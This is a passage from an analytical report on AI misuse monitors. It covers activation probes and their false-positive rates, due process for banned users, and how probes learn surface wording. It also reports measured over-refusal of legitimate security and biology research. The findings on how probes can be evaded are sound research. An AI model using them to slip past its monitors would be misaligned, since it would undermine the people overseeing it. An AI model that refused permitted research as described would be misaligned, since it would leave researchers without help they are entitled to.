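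The comparison is closer when a company builds a chatbot whose conversations it cannot read. In May 2026 Meta launched a WhatsApp mode that processes chats with its AI inside hardware that Meta cannot see into. If Meta added a monitor that sent risk scores back to the company, it would be extracting information from a system it had designed to be closed to itself, much as client-side scanning does. Without such a monitor, though, a provider that cannot see a conversation cannot step in to prevent harm, as Christakis points out in the second part of his study.

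## The case for allowing monitoring with procedural rights

A third position is that a company may screen every conversation if it treats the people it acts against fairly. Under this view, the company should tell anyone who loses an answer or an account because of a flag what happened and why, and let them have the decision reviewed. Supporters borrow from due process, the body of law on how a government must treat people before it takes something from them. They don't need to settle whether screening counts as surveillance, because even a justified monitor will sometimes flag the wrong person.

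A right to appeal only partly answers the privacy objection. It helps people whom a monitor flags, but not people who avoid asking a question because the company might be watching.

### What due process requires

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the federal government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth Amendment places the same limit on the states. In 1951 Justice Felix Frankfurter described the core of due process as giving a person "notice of the case against him and opportunity to meet it".

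*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) concerned how much of a hearing a person should get, and when. Eldridge had received federal disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency told him in a letter that his disability had ended, gave its reasons and invited more evidence. He disputed the finding by letter, but the government stopped the payments. Eldridge sued, arguing that he should have had a hearing first. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court had given welfare recipients the right to a hearing before their benefits were stopped, including the chance to speak in person, confront witnesses and get a reasoned decision from someone impartial.

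Eldridge lost. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reprints the opinion, in which the Court weighed three factors:

1. the private interest that the decision affects
2. the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards

On the first factor, disability benefits did not depend on financial need, and anyone who won an appeal got back pay. Losing them by mistake would therefore usually do less harm than losing welfare, although the Court considered the wait of more than a year for a final decision a serious hardship. On the second, a hearing would add little because most decisions rested on doctors' reports, and recipients could see their files and reply in writing. The Court thought hearings more useful where a decision depends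 on whether someone is telling the truth. On the third, hearings for everyone would cost a lot, partly because payments would continue while recipients waited.

The Court also declined to rely on appeal statistics alone. The parties cited reversal rates for the same system ranging from 3.3% overall to 58.6% for one group of appealed decisions. Readers would face a similar problem if an AI company published only the share of appeals that succeed, because people who appeal are not typical of everyone it flags.

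### Why the constitutional rule does not bind AI companies

The US Constitution doesn't require Anthropic, Google or OpenAI to give their users these procedural rights. Its due process clauses restrain governments, and courts extend constitutional duties to private bodies only in narrow circumstances.

The Supreme Court took a narrow view of when the First Amendment binds private bodies in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck*, a 2019 free speech case. Two producers had made a film criticising the private non-profit that ran Manhattan's public access television channels. The non-profit aired the film but later suspended them. New York City had chosen the non-profit to run the channels, and state rules required it to air submissions in the order they arrived. The Court still held that the non-profit was a private body and was not bound by the First Amendment.

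A Harvard Law Review comment on *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) lists three ways a private body can become a "state actor". The state may compel its actions, become entwined in its operations, or delegate a public function to it. The third applies only if the government has "traditionally and exclusively performed the function", according to the ABA Journal's *Kavanaugh decision rejects First Amendment claim against public access channel*. Running elections or a company town qualifies, but very little else does, and running a chatbot clearly doesn't. A user would have a better argument if a law compelled the company to block the conversation.

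Critics say the ruling protects the wrong party. An American Constitution Society article, *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck*, points out that the Court defended editorial freedom that New York law had never given the channels' owner. This criticism is weaker for chatbots, because an AI company does decide what its model will answer. The Harvard comment raises a concern more relevant to AI, which is that governments can push private intermediaries to restrict speech on their behalf, as when US officials pressed credit card companies to stop processing donations to WikiLeaks. If officials pressed an AI company to widen its monitoring, a broad reading of *Halleck* could leave affected users without a constitutional claim.

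The argument for holding private services to a similar standard is that due process protects people from powerful decision-makers they cannot easily avoid, and a private company can be one. This argument is currently only moderately strong for chatbots, because a user banned from Claude can open a ChatGPT account, whereas Eldridge had no other disability program to turn to. But only a few companies offer the most capable models, and Anthropic has told other labs about some of the accounts it banned. A researcher or small business that has built its work around one model may also have no good substitute.

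*Halleck* does not prevent legislatures from requiring notice and appeals. The non-profit in that case remained subject to state law. The European Union has imposed both requirements on online platforms.

### Due process for automated decisions

*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) is about government computer systems that cut off benefits or keep people off planes. Danielle Citron, a law professor, found that some of these systems gave people no useful notice, and that others kept no record of the facts and rules behind a decision, so nobody could review it properly. Officials who hear appeals also tend to presume that the computer is right, and Citron cites psychological research showing that people readily defer to automated systems. A company reviewing a ban could reduce this deference by having the reviewer read the conversation before seeing its risk score.

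Citron also argues that the *Mathews* test undervalues close examination of a computer system. Suppose it costs $100,000 to have experts work out why a monitor keeps flagging vaccine researchers, and a wrongful ban costs each researcher $500. In any single appeal, the examination costs far more than the ban. But if the same fault has led to 1,000 bans, it has done $500,000 of damage, five times the cost of the examination. A test that weighs one person's case at a time tends to miss that total.

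According to Citron, programmers often change a rule accidentally when they turn it into code. This can happen even more easily with a probe, because its training examples may not match the company's published policy. Because of this risk, Citron proposes quality control in addition to better notices and hearings. Officials would investigate the system themselves, so that correcting it does not depend on each affected person proving it wrong.

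*The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) applies these ideas to private companies that score people, using credit scores as its main example. Lenders and landlords may rely on a score whose method is a trade secret. Citron and Pasquale want regulators to test such systems for accuracy and fairness. They also want individuals to have a meaningful chance to challenge a score that puts them in the wrong category, and a human reviewer who can respond to serious concerns.

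A borrower who learns what lowers a credit score may start paying bills on time, which is what lenders want, but an attacker who learns exactly what triggers a misuse monitor's probe may use that knowledge to get past it. Companies therefore have good reason to keep the technical details confidential, and this secrecy makes testing by an outside body more important. But the risk of evasion hardly justifies refusing to tell a banned user which rule the company thinks they broke.

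The Santa Clara Principles turn similar ideas into a list of duties for online platforms. A group of human rights organisations and academics wrote the first version in 2018, and a wider coalition that included EFF produced a longer one in 2021. Apple, Meta and Google are among the 12 large companies that have endorsed the principles. They cover three main subjects:

- **Numbers.** Companies should publish how many accounts they suspend and how many appeals succeed, with separate figures for cases that automated detection flagged first.
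- **Notice.** Users should learn which content broke which rule, how the company detected it, and whether a government was involved. They should still be able to read the notice after losing the account.
- **Appeal.** People who took no part in the first decision should review it, consider any new information from the user and explain the result.

Companies should also automate enforcement only when they have "sufficiently high confidence" in its accuracy. The coalition wrote the principles for posts and other user content, and says it did not design them as a template for regulation. The rules on suspended accounts apply easily to chatbots, but the rules on removed content fit less well, because a chatbot that refuses a request withholds the company's own output and doesn't remove anything the user has published.

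### From a refused answer to a police report

The *Mathews* factors can guide what a company ought to do even where the Constitution does not bind it. Take again the man who asks whether his father could catch bird flu from sick chickens. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags him, and compare four things the company might do:

| Action | What he stands to lose | What a review could put right | Burden of review |
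|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | One answer, which he can look for elsewhere | Little, as he has probably moved on | Very high if someone reviews every flag |
| Weaker model | Some accuracy, perhaps without knowing it | Little for one answer, more if it keeps happening | Very high if someone reviews every switch |
| Ban | His saved work, paid access and anything that depends on them | A lot, because he can explain why he asked | Moderate if only appealed bans get a review |
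| Police report | His privacy and reputation, possibly his liberty | A lot, but mainly before the report goes out | Low if reports are rare |

A user who is refused an answer is owed a plain message that a safety filter stopped it, and a way to report a mistake. Having a person review every refusal would be disproportionate. Suppose a service handles 100 million exchanges a day and flags 0.05% of them, as in Anthropic's trial. Spending ten minutes on each of the 50,000 flags would require more than 1,000 full-time reviewers.

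Switching a flagged user to a weaker model is a milder measure only if he knows about it. Otherwise he may trust an answer about his father's health that the better model would have corrected. The company's main duty is therefore to tell him immediately. It should also let people with a professional need, such as vets, apply for wider access if they are switched repeatedly.

A ban calls for much more. The company should tell the user which rule and conversation led to it, let him explain himself, and have a person who did not make the first decision review the case. His reason for asking matters here, and the Court thought hearings most useful for questions of this sort. The burden is also manageable. If the owners of 5% of the 1.45 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the second half of 2025 had appealed, and each appeal had taken half an hour, about 35 full-time reviewers could have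 handled them all.

The review can usually come after the ban. In *Goldberg*, the Supreme Court required a hearing beforehand because losing welfare benefits could leave someone without the means to live. Losing a chatbot account rarely does that, and a dangerous user could do harm while waiting for a hearing. But the Court has also considered how long a wrongful loss lasts, so a review that takes months would be too slow. If the concern is limited to biology, the company could block only biology requests until it decides.

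An apology may not undo the damage of a mistaken police report, so most of the user's protection has to come before the report is made. But warning the user could defeat the report's purpose. The company can partly make up for the lack of a hearing by having two people independently read the whole conversation and write down their reasons before anyone contacts the police. In an emergency, one reader may have to be enough. The company should tell the user about the report once doing so no longer endangers anyone.

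### Appeals or audits

Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, thinks reformers have put too much faith in appeals. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), Douek argues that platforms make too many decisions, too quickly, to treat each one as a small court case, and that giving users ever more individual rights produces "accountability theatre". On this view, the decisions that matter most come earlier, when a company designs the system. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek 2021) had already argued that moderation always involves mistakes, so the useful questions are which error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error to prefer.

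Better training data can reduce an activation monitor's mistakes more than individual appeals do. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 250 exchanges in a million. If 2% of those users appeal and all of them win, the company corrects five mistakes. Better training examples that halved the false positives would prevent 125. Appeals also don't uncover missed attacks, because an attacker who got an answer has no reason to complain. Douek's remedies include annual plans, compliance reports, quality checks and audits, with a government agency to enforce them.

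In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023), Kate Klonick, also a legal scholar, replies that Douek presents a false choice. She agrees that individual appeals often come too late and offer too little, but sees them as part of the system Douek wants to improve. She doubts that audits and reports would avoid the charge of theatre either, citing research in factories where closer observation led workers to hide what they did. She worries most about the proposed agency, which would have power over the "quality" of speech decisions without a clear definition of quality. An agency that judged how well chatbots refuse requests could raise the same concern.

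Klonick is right that the two remedies are compatible, mainly because they correct different errors. An auditor with a large sample of conversations can discover that a probe flags vets far too often or performs badly in Portuguese, which no single vet could show. But the auditor sees only the conversations, and may not know that the man's father really keeps chickens. An audit also doesn't give anyone an account back. Most auditors would be impressed if 99% of a company's bans were correct, but among 100,000 bans there would still be 1,000 people with a good case for getting their accounts back.

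Douek's priorities therefore make most sense for refusals and switches to a weaker model, where each loss is small and hardly anyone will appeal. For bans, a company also needs to offer appeals, and can use the successful ones to find faults in the monitor. The Santa Clara Principles already combine both approaches to some extent, but they only encourage companies to open their systems to outside auditors. Without an outside audit, only the company that chose the threshold checks whether it chose well.

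## Whether a probe can detect a user's intent

A company that bans someone for misuse is judging a person, but a probe scores only the activations that a text produces. Researchers often describe such probes as detecting "intent". That description is accurate only if the score tracks the purpose of the person asking, rather than the topic of the text or the harmfulness of the answer.

A request can be about a dangerous topic even when a full answer would harm nobody, as when a historian asks why armies stockpiled nerve gas. A user can also have a bad purpose when the topic and the answer are both innocent. For example, a burglar might ask for a train timetable.

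Suppose two people paste the same code for a login page into a chatbot and type "List the security flaws in this code." One wrote the code and wants to fix it, while the other stole it and wants to break in. Because the text is identical, the model computes the same activations and the probe gives both requests the same score, however it is trained. At best, the score could reflect how often people who send that text are attackers. If 1 in 1,000 are, flagging the request flags 999 developers for every attacker.

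*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) models whether a request is harmful as H = h(T, I, C), where T is the request's text, I is the user's intent and C is the context, including whether the user has permission to do the work. The probe has access only to T, but it can pick up intent expressed there, because users may state their purpose outright and people with different purposes often write differently.

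Some decisions don't depend on the user's intent. If instructions for making a virus more contagious are unsafe to give to almost anyone, a company can refuse to provide them without knowing why the user wants them. But banning a user or reporting them to the police implies something about the person, so it requires evidence of their purpose.

### What the training labels measure

The labels used to train the deployed probes describe requests and answers. For Gemini, cybersecurity experts selected short prompts and labelled them as attacks or as harmless. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* gives "How do I execute a SQL injection attack" as an example of an attack prompt. SQL injection is a way of breaking into a database through a web form. A request to explain how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 counts as harmless, so the experts were not labelling prompts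 by topic alone. But a student on a security course could type the SQL injection question, and the experts were classifying only the request, with no information about the sender.

OpenAI's first tier, described earlier, checks for a topic. Anthropic labels whole exchanges, including the model's reply, so its labels come closest to measuring how harmful the answer is. Cunningham and colleagues trained probes on labels from a larger classifier, a version of Claude Sonnet 4, and found that these worked about as well as the labels from their synthetic data. A probe trained this way learns to reproduce another model's judgement of a text.

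Research papers can use "intent" loosely. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trains probes on texts from 29 public datasets to classify "user intent". The malicious class includes indirect prompt injections, where the user is usually the victim of an attacker who hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page.

Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built 115 sets of prompts for *OpenSafeIntent* to test how chatbots adjust their answers. Each set contains a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task. Human annotators nearly always agreed that the wording fitted its category. Purpose is evidently easy to recognise when the writer includes it in the prompt, but real users often give no reason for asking.

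OpenAI has partly moved away from judging intent for this reason. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) report that the company's o3 model answered a technical question about fireworks but refused when the same request was worded more suspiciously. They trained GPT-5 to keep its answers safe instead of making a yes-or-no judgement about the user. They still sort their evaluation prompts by intent, based on the prompt alone, and concede that these labels are "relatively subjective".

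### High stakes and misuse

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested how well probes trained on artificial examples work on real text. They trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to recognise conversations that could have serious consequences. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training examples. Its first examples relied too heavily on particular words, so the researchers had it invent situations before writing messages about them, and then removed examples whose label could be guessed from particular words.

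The probes were tested on six other datasets, mostly of real text, including medical records and conversations about mental health. The average AUROC was above 0.91. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A probe that ranks conversations well by their stakes can still miss many high-stakes ones when the threshold allows few false positives. With the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model on the same task. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend probes as a first filter. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the probe may partly have learned to reproduce GPT-4o's labelling of high stakes, although people who checked samples mostly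 agreed with the labels.

High stakes are also different from misuse. In one high-stakes training example, the writer complains angrily about dangerous negligence on a construction site and wants to prevent harm. Someone who asks a model for fifty fake restaurant reviews is misusing it, but little is at stake. The AUROC of 0.91 therefore doesn't measure how well probes detect misuse, let alone malice.

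Some of the probe's mistakes came from single words. One test message was a question about whether it was wrong to collect a food delivery through emergency exit doors. The probe classified it as high-stakes, but changed the classification to low-stakes when the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

### Probes that learn wording

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that errors of this kind are typical. They trained probes on seven open models to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones. The probes were almost perfectly accurate on new examples from the same datasets, but some recognised almost none of the harmful requests in other collections. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases also usually scored above 95% on the original datasets.

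The researchers tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in prompts but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama 3.1 8B still flagged about 79% of the harmless rewrites of one dataset. After GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content, the probe flagged only 4%. It had largely learned the phrasing of that dataset's harmful instructions.

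Yet when the researchers asked three of the models directly whether a request was harmful, the models were right at least 96% of the time. Their activations presumably carried this information at some point, and the probes had failed to use it. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) offers a partial remedy. Adding a short instruction to classify the request, just before reading the activations, improved detection of malicious inputs.

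The choice of training data explains part of the failure. Wang and colleagues trained their probes without harmless requests that closely resembled the harmful ones, whereas Google and Anthropic include such examples in training. Schwarz examined this difference using 450 pairs of requests, one harmful and one legitimate, on the same topic and in a similar form. Five probes trained on ordinary datasets had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on broad test data, but between 0.70 and 0.86 on the main set of 70 pairs.

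The harmful request in a pair usually still scored higher than the harmless one, but it was hard to find one threshold that worked for every pair. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 6 and 4 in a pair about burglary, and 9 and 7 in a pair about malware. A threshold of 5 blocks the legitimate malware question, and a threshold of 8 lets the harmful burglary request through. Schwarz's main probes, using thresholds carried over from training, caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also blocked between 69% and 99% of the legitimate ones.

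Probes trained on the matched pairs themselves did far better, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on pairs held back for testing. But a word-counting classifier trained on the same pairs reached about 0.95 without using any activations. Language models had written the requests, and the wording evidently still revealed the correct label for many of them.

Some probes raise far fewer false alarms than others. On the harmless questions in XSTest, a public test that includes questions such as how to "kill" a computer program, Wang and colleagues' probes raised false alarms 40–80% of the time, while Schwarz's main probes did so at most 1.2% of the time. The gap suggests that the choice of layer, training data and threshold matters as much as the general method. It also means that a good result on one set of harmless questions is weak evidence about another.

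### What activations add to the text

Combining a probe with a classifier that reads the text improved results in Anthropic's tests, described earlier. McKenzie and colleagues found the same, even when they used a small language model that performed worse than the probe. If probes only counted suspicious words, the combination should have achieved little.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that, in each of 12 models, a single set of weights separated harmful from harmless prompts, and 100 labelled examples of each kind were enough to find it. But different ways of reading the same layer produced almost unrelated sets of weights. The paper concludes that the method does not isolate a unique feature, and its results give no evidence of a single internal signal for malice that every probe would find.

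Activations probably contain some of the model's interpretation of a text, which a small separate classifier may miss. Better training can help a probe detect more of that interpretation. For example, *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) trains a probe to use evidence from several parts of a text, which reduces false alarms when experts use the same terms as attackers.

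None of this solves the problem posed by the two people with the same code. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing every probe's performance with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well simple features of the input predict the target, and the ceiling is the best anyone could predict it from the full input. A probe that beats the floor has found something beyond those simple features. It cannot beat the ceiling, because the model computes its activations from the input. The ceiling may be low when the target is a user's unstated purpose.

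A company could still try to train a probe to detect intent directly, using the few users whose aims it has confirmed. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) suggests that the shortage of such cases may be less of an obstacle than it seems. With one to ten positive examples, probes usually worked better when trained with hundreds or thousands of negative examples than with an equal number. However, the tasks were detecting spam and detecting dishonest answers by a model, and the researchers kept only cases where the model could identify the right answer. A model can often recognise spam from the email's text, but a request for a code review may contain no evidence of the user's purpose.

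### Guesses about the user

Probes can also predict a user's traits. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes on Llama 2 to predict a user's age, gender, education and social class. They had language models play users with assigned traits, added the words "I think the age of this user is" (or another trait) after the conversation, and read the activations at that point. The best probes were right between 94% and 98% of the time on conversations simulated in this way.

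The chatbot's internal guesses about a user could change its answers. It had suggested direct flights to Hawaii, but when the researchers altered its activations to represent a poorer user, it answered that there were none. In a trial with 19 people, however, the system often got women's gender wrong. Language models playing a woman or a pensioner may rely on stereotypes that real people do not fit.

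Garg later found that the users' wording alone predicts the traits about as well as the original probes did, so the probes' accuracy does not establish that the model forms a representation of its user, though it doesn't rule it out. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that probes trained on planted cues do not recover what a model infers in natural conversation, while probes trained on the model's own inferences transfer much better.

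A probe for "this user seems malicious" is technically conceivable, but none of the published designs from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI includes one. Its output would reflect the model's guess about the user, including any prejudice in that guess. If the model associated broken English with fraud, the probe could flag people for their English. McKenzie and colleagues warn that probes for sensitive attributes, such as users' vulnerabilities, could make manipulation and surveillance easier.

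### Account history and verified purposes

Several messages usually reveal more about a user's intent than one does, but probes do not always detect attacks better when they have more messages. In Google's tests, the probe that the researchers selected for further study missed about 9% of short attack prompts and 26% of attacks that built up over several turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the same multi-turn conversations as text, missed about 14%.

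An account's history can add much more. Suppose again that 1 in 1,000 people who send a certain request are attackers. If the company then notices something in the account's history that is 50 times as common among attackers as among other senders, the chance that this user is an attacker rises to about 5%. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises it to about 71%.

Independent evidence of intent is hard to get. A professional security tester asks about break-ins every working day, so ten flags from the same probe may all reflect the same job. Account history is better evidence when it adds a different kind of information, such as a payment card linked to earlier fraud or a target that the user has no permission to test. Schwarz suggests using authenticated proof of a user's role, ownership and authorization. That would distinguish the two people with the same code if the developer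 could prove ownership, but even an authorized employee can have bad intentions.

No published study appears to have compared probe scores with independently verified purposes. Schwarz's labels describe the action requested but don't show whether the user was actually authorized to take it. A proper test would need similar requests from people whose aims researchers had established without using the monitor, such as security testers with a client's written permission and offenders whose chat logs had come out in court. People would also have to judge the same texts without knowing who wrote them, to show whether the probe did better than a careful reader. Banned accounts could not replace the offenders in this test because the company's monitors helped select them, so a probe would get credit for finding people the monitors had already flagged.

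## How often innocent users are flagged, and which users

A probe that scores the same code equally whether it comes from a developer or a thief will sometimes flag the developer. Google DeepMind's January 2026 study, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, contains the most detailed public figures on how often this happens. The study's main probe wrongly flagged fewer than 1 in 100 ordinary coding prompts, but about 1 in 15 harmless security questions and 1 in 9 harmless security conversations.

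### Google's test of a cyber-misuse probe

The probe was designed to detect user inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash that asked for help with a cyberattack. It used activations from a layer halfway through the model and did not consider Gemini's answer. It computed a weighted average of its scores over every run of ten neighbouring tokens, then used the highest average as the score for the whole input. One suspicious phrase can therefore trigger a flag, however much innocent text surrounds it.

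The researchers measured false positives on four kinds of harmless input:

| Test set | What it contains | Share wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 33,132 short coding prompts | 0.7% |
| Very long inputs | 812 coding requests embedded in whole code libraries, averaging over 900,000 tokens | 1.23% |
| Security questions | Short requests that resemble attacks, such as asking for a review of code for flaws | 6.71% |
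| Security conversations | Artificial exchanges of several turns that resemble the build-up to an attack but stay harmless | 11.48% |

The false positive rate on very long inputs depends heavily on the probe's design. One alternative flagged 82% of harmless very long inputs, while a simple average over all tokens flagged only 0.5% but missed 99% of the attacks hidden in long inputs.

The two security figures seem to come from small test sets. They match 10 errors in 149 prompts and 7 errors in 61 conversations, and the paper's other rates fit the same totals. If those counts are right, the true error rate for such conversations could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 22%.

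These figures describe the probe alone, on examples that researchers collected or wrote, so they are not error rates from live use. The harmless questions look like attacks by design, so a security worker's average question may be less likely to cause a false alarm. A deployed system may also have a second classifier that overrules the probe.

### Error weights and who bears the mistakes

The researchers chose the threshold that gave the lowest weighted average error on a separate set of validation data. They weighted each kind of mistake by how bad they judged it to be, giving 50 to the error rate on ordinary prompts, 5 to the rate of missed attacks, and 2 to the error rate on hard negatives (the harmless security questions and conversations).

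With these weights, wrongly flagging one more of every hundred ordinary prompts counts as much as missing ten more of every hundred attacks, or wrongly flagging 25 more of every hundred security questions. The researchers say they chose the weights because attacks are very rare and a monitor should almost never flag ordinary users. They consider it acceptable to flag hard negatives occasionally.

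This choice protects ordinary programmers and leaves more of the errors to people who work in security. Even a weight of 2 overstates the protection security workers got, because the paper's list of datasets shows no hard negatives (harmless security questions) in the validation data. Errors on these questions counted in the final comparison of probes but apparently did not affect the threshold.

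An earlier version of the study gave missed attacks a weight of 1. The researchers raised it because the probes were missing too many. The paper reports both sets of results for the same probe design:

| Error | Missed attacks weighted 1 | Missed attacks weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Security questions flagged | 2.01% | 6.71% |
| Security conversations flagged | 1.64% | 11.48% |
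| Short attacks missed | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 39.38% | 26.25% |

If a service receives 1,000 harmless security questions for every short attack, raising the weight from 1 to 5 flags 47 more of those questions and catches, on average, 0.08 more attacks. That is about 580 more wrongly flagged questions for each additional attack caught. This may be justified if the attack would have shut down a hospital and each flag only delays an answer, but it would be much harder to defend if each flag led to a ban.

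Schwarz found a similar trade-off. The main probes blocked most of the legitimate requests. Three alternative types of probe blocked fewer, but they caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests.

### Why most flags can be wrong

The share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate as well as on the probe. If *r* is the base rate, *t* the share of attacks caught and *f* the false positive rate, then:

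precision = r·t / (r·t + (1 − r)·f)

Suppose a million prompts include 100 attacks, and the rest resemble Google's ordinary coding prompts. The probe misses 8.58% of short attacks, so it catches about 91. It also flags 0.7% of the other 999,900 prompts, or about 7,000. Only about 91 of the roughly 7,090 flagged prompts are attacks, a precision of about 1.3%.

The base rate in this example is invented, but the conclusion holds for a wide range of base rates. With ten times as many attacks, precision would still be about 12%. With 100 attacks in a million, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000 for half the flags to be right.

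Suppose 1% of the harmless prompts are security questions like those in the test. They would produce about 670 false flags, nearly 9% of the total. A company that looked only at its overall false-positive rate could easily miss this, because the other 99% of prompts would dominate the average.

A second classifier can greatly raise precision if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the probe. Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the text, wrongly flags 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts and misses the same share of short attacks as the probe. Suppose a company acts only when both flag a prompt. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 21 false flags remain in the million prompts, along with 84 real attacks, and precision rises to 80%. But if the probe also flags every prompt that Flash wrongly flags, about 3,000 false flags remain and precision is at most 3%.

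Google's cascade accepts the probe's verdict when the score is very high or very low and sends the cases in between to Flash. Sending about 8% of inputs to Flash gave a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, although the margins of error were wide. The paper does not give separate false positive rates for the cascade. Flash on its own wrongly flagged 14.09% of the harmless security questions and 19.67% of the harmless conversations, which is worse than the probe. Adding Flash could therefore help ordinary users but do little for security workers.

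### How flags build up on one account

A small chance of error on each prompt adds up for someone who asks many similar questions. If each harmless security question has a 6.71% chance of a false flag, someone who asks ten of them has about a 50% chance of being flagged at least once (1 − 0.9329^10). A programmer asking ordinary coding questions, at 0.7% each, would reach the same risk after about 100 prompts.

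This calculation assumes that each question has an independent chance of being falsely flagged. But one person's questions are related, as with the security tester whose ten flags all came from the same job. False flags will therefore tend to cluster, with many security workers getting none and some getting a lot.

Clustering matters most when a company acts on repeated flags. Suppose a company reviews any account that gets three flags in ten questions. If the errors were independent, about 2.5% of innocent security workers would reach three flags. At the other extreme, if the probe flagged 6.71% of them on every question and never flagged the rest, 6.71% would reach three. Each of them would have ten flags by the last question, which an investigator could easily mistake for persistent misuse.

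In OpenAI's Codex, a flag for suspicious cyber activity sent that request to a weaker model, and repeated flags could send all of the account's requests there, according to the developer blog post *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026). The user then had to wait or apply for trusted access. The post says developers had reported dozens of false positives on Codex's public code page. It describes the monitors as classifiers but doesn't specify whether they include probes.

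### Security workers

The companies expect some of these errors. When Anthropic introduced its cyber probes, it warned of "friction for legitimate research and some defensive work", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). OpenAI has also said that its monitors may affect security professionals while it calibrates its policies and classifiers. Neither warning includes an estimate of how often this happens.

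The best evidence from real security work is about refusals by the models themselves. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, yet the models refused or gave deliberately vague help 12.2% of the time. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening (closing off ways into a computer) and zero for reading logs.

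The models refused 21.8% of the students' requests that mentioned authorization and 11.6% of the others. Harder tasks explain only part of this gap, because the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7% when the researchers removed the mentions of authorization. Attackers often claim to be authorized, so a model may learn to treat the claim as a warning sign. Honest users who explain that they have permission could therefore make a false alarm more likely.

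All three models in that study date from 2024, and newer ones may behave quite differently. The study also did not measure probe flags, but a probe trained on similar examples could learn the same associations, and Google's figures show that harmless security questions are a problem for probes too.

### Biologists

Cunningham and colleagues set Anthropic's probe and the text classifiers to flag the same share of ordinary conversations, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. They do not say how much more often. Two monitors can therefore look equally accurate on general traffic even though one wrongly flags scientists more often.

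*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how complete commercial systems respond to biological research tasks. It combines 61 routine tasks adapted from published papers with 46 new tasks that conceal a hazard, such as a toxin's sequence, in an attached file. One routine task is a request for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles antivenom research.

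The 16 combinations of model and agent software refused between 7% and 74% of routine tasks. Most refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model had reasoned about the task. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model declined 4%. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers kept obvious warning words out of the hazardous tasks, while the routine ones were full of terms such as "pathogen".

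Not all of these refusals are mistakes. Wintermute and colleagues say the routine tasks are not perfectly safe and a cautious provider could reasonably refuse some of them. The providers have not disclosed what kind of filter blocked the tasks, so the results show how much legitimate biology the safeguards obstruct, but not how much of that is due to probes.

How often biologists' requests are refused varies greatly by company. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on protein-design requests in matched sets of three. Each set applied the same task to a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and a toxin or other tightly controlled target. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95% across the models. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others, and almost all of Anthropic's refusals carried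 the same reason. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that a filter stopped requests before they reached the model, rather than the model reasoning about each one.

The models that refused most often were not always the best at separating harmless requests from the most dangerous ones. Grok 4.20 did this best but ranked only seventh for refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse at it than earlier versions, and no better at catching the dangerous requests. When such a system blocks a researcher, the researcher loses useful help and no one is noticeably safer.

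### Other languages and dialects

A probe trained in English may work poorly in languages that the underlying model knows less well. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained probes on English prompts for two small open models and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. When the harmless prompts were unlike the harmful ones, the probes worked almost perfectly everywhere. The results changed when the harmless prompts resembled the harmful ones. On one of the models, AUROC was:

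- 0.997 in English
- 0.993 in French
- 0.791 in Telugu
- 0.786 in Swahili
- 0.561 in Amharic, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing

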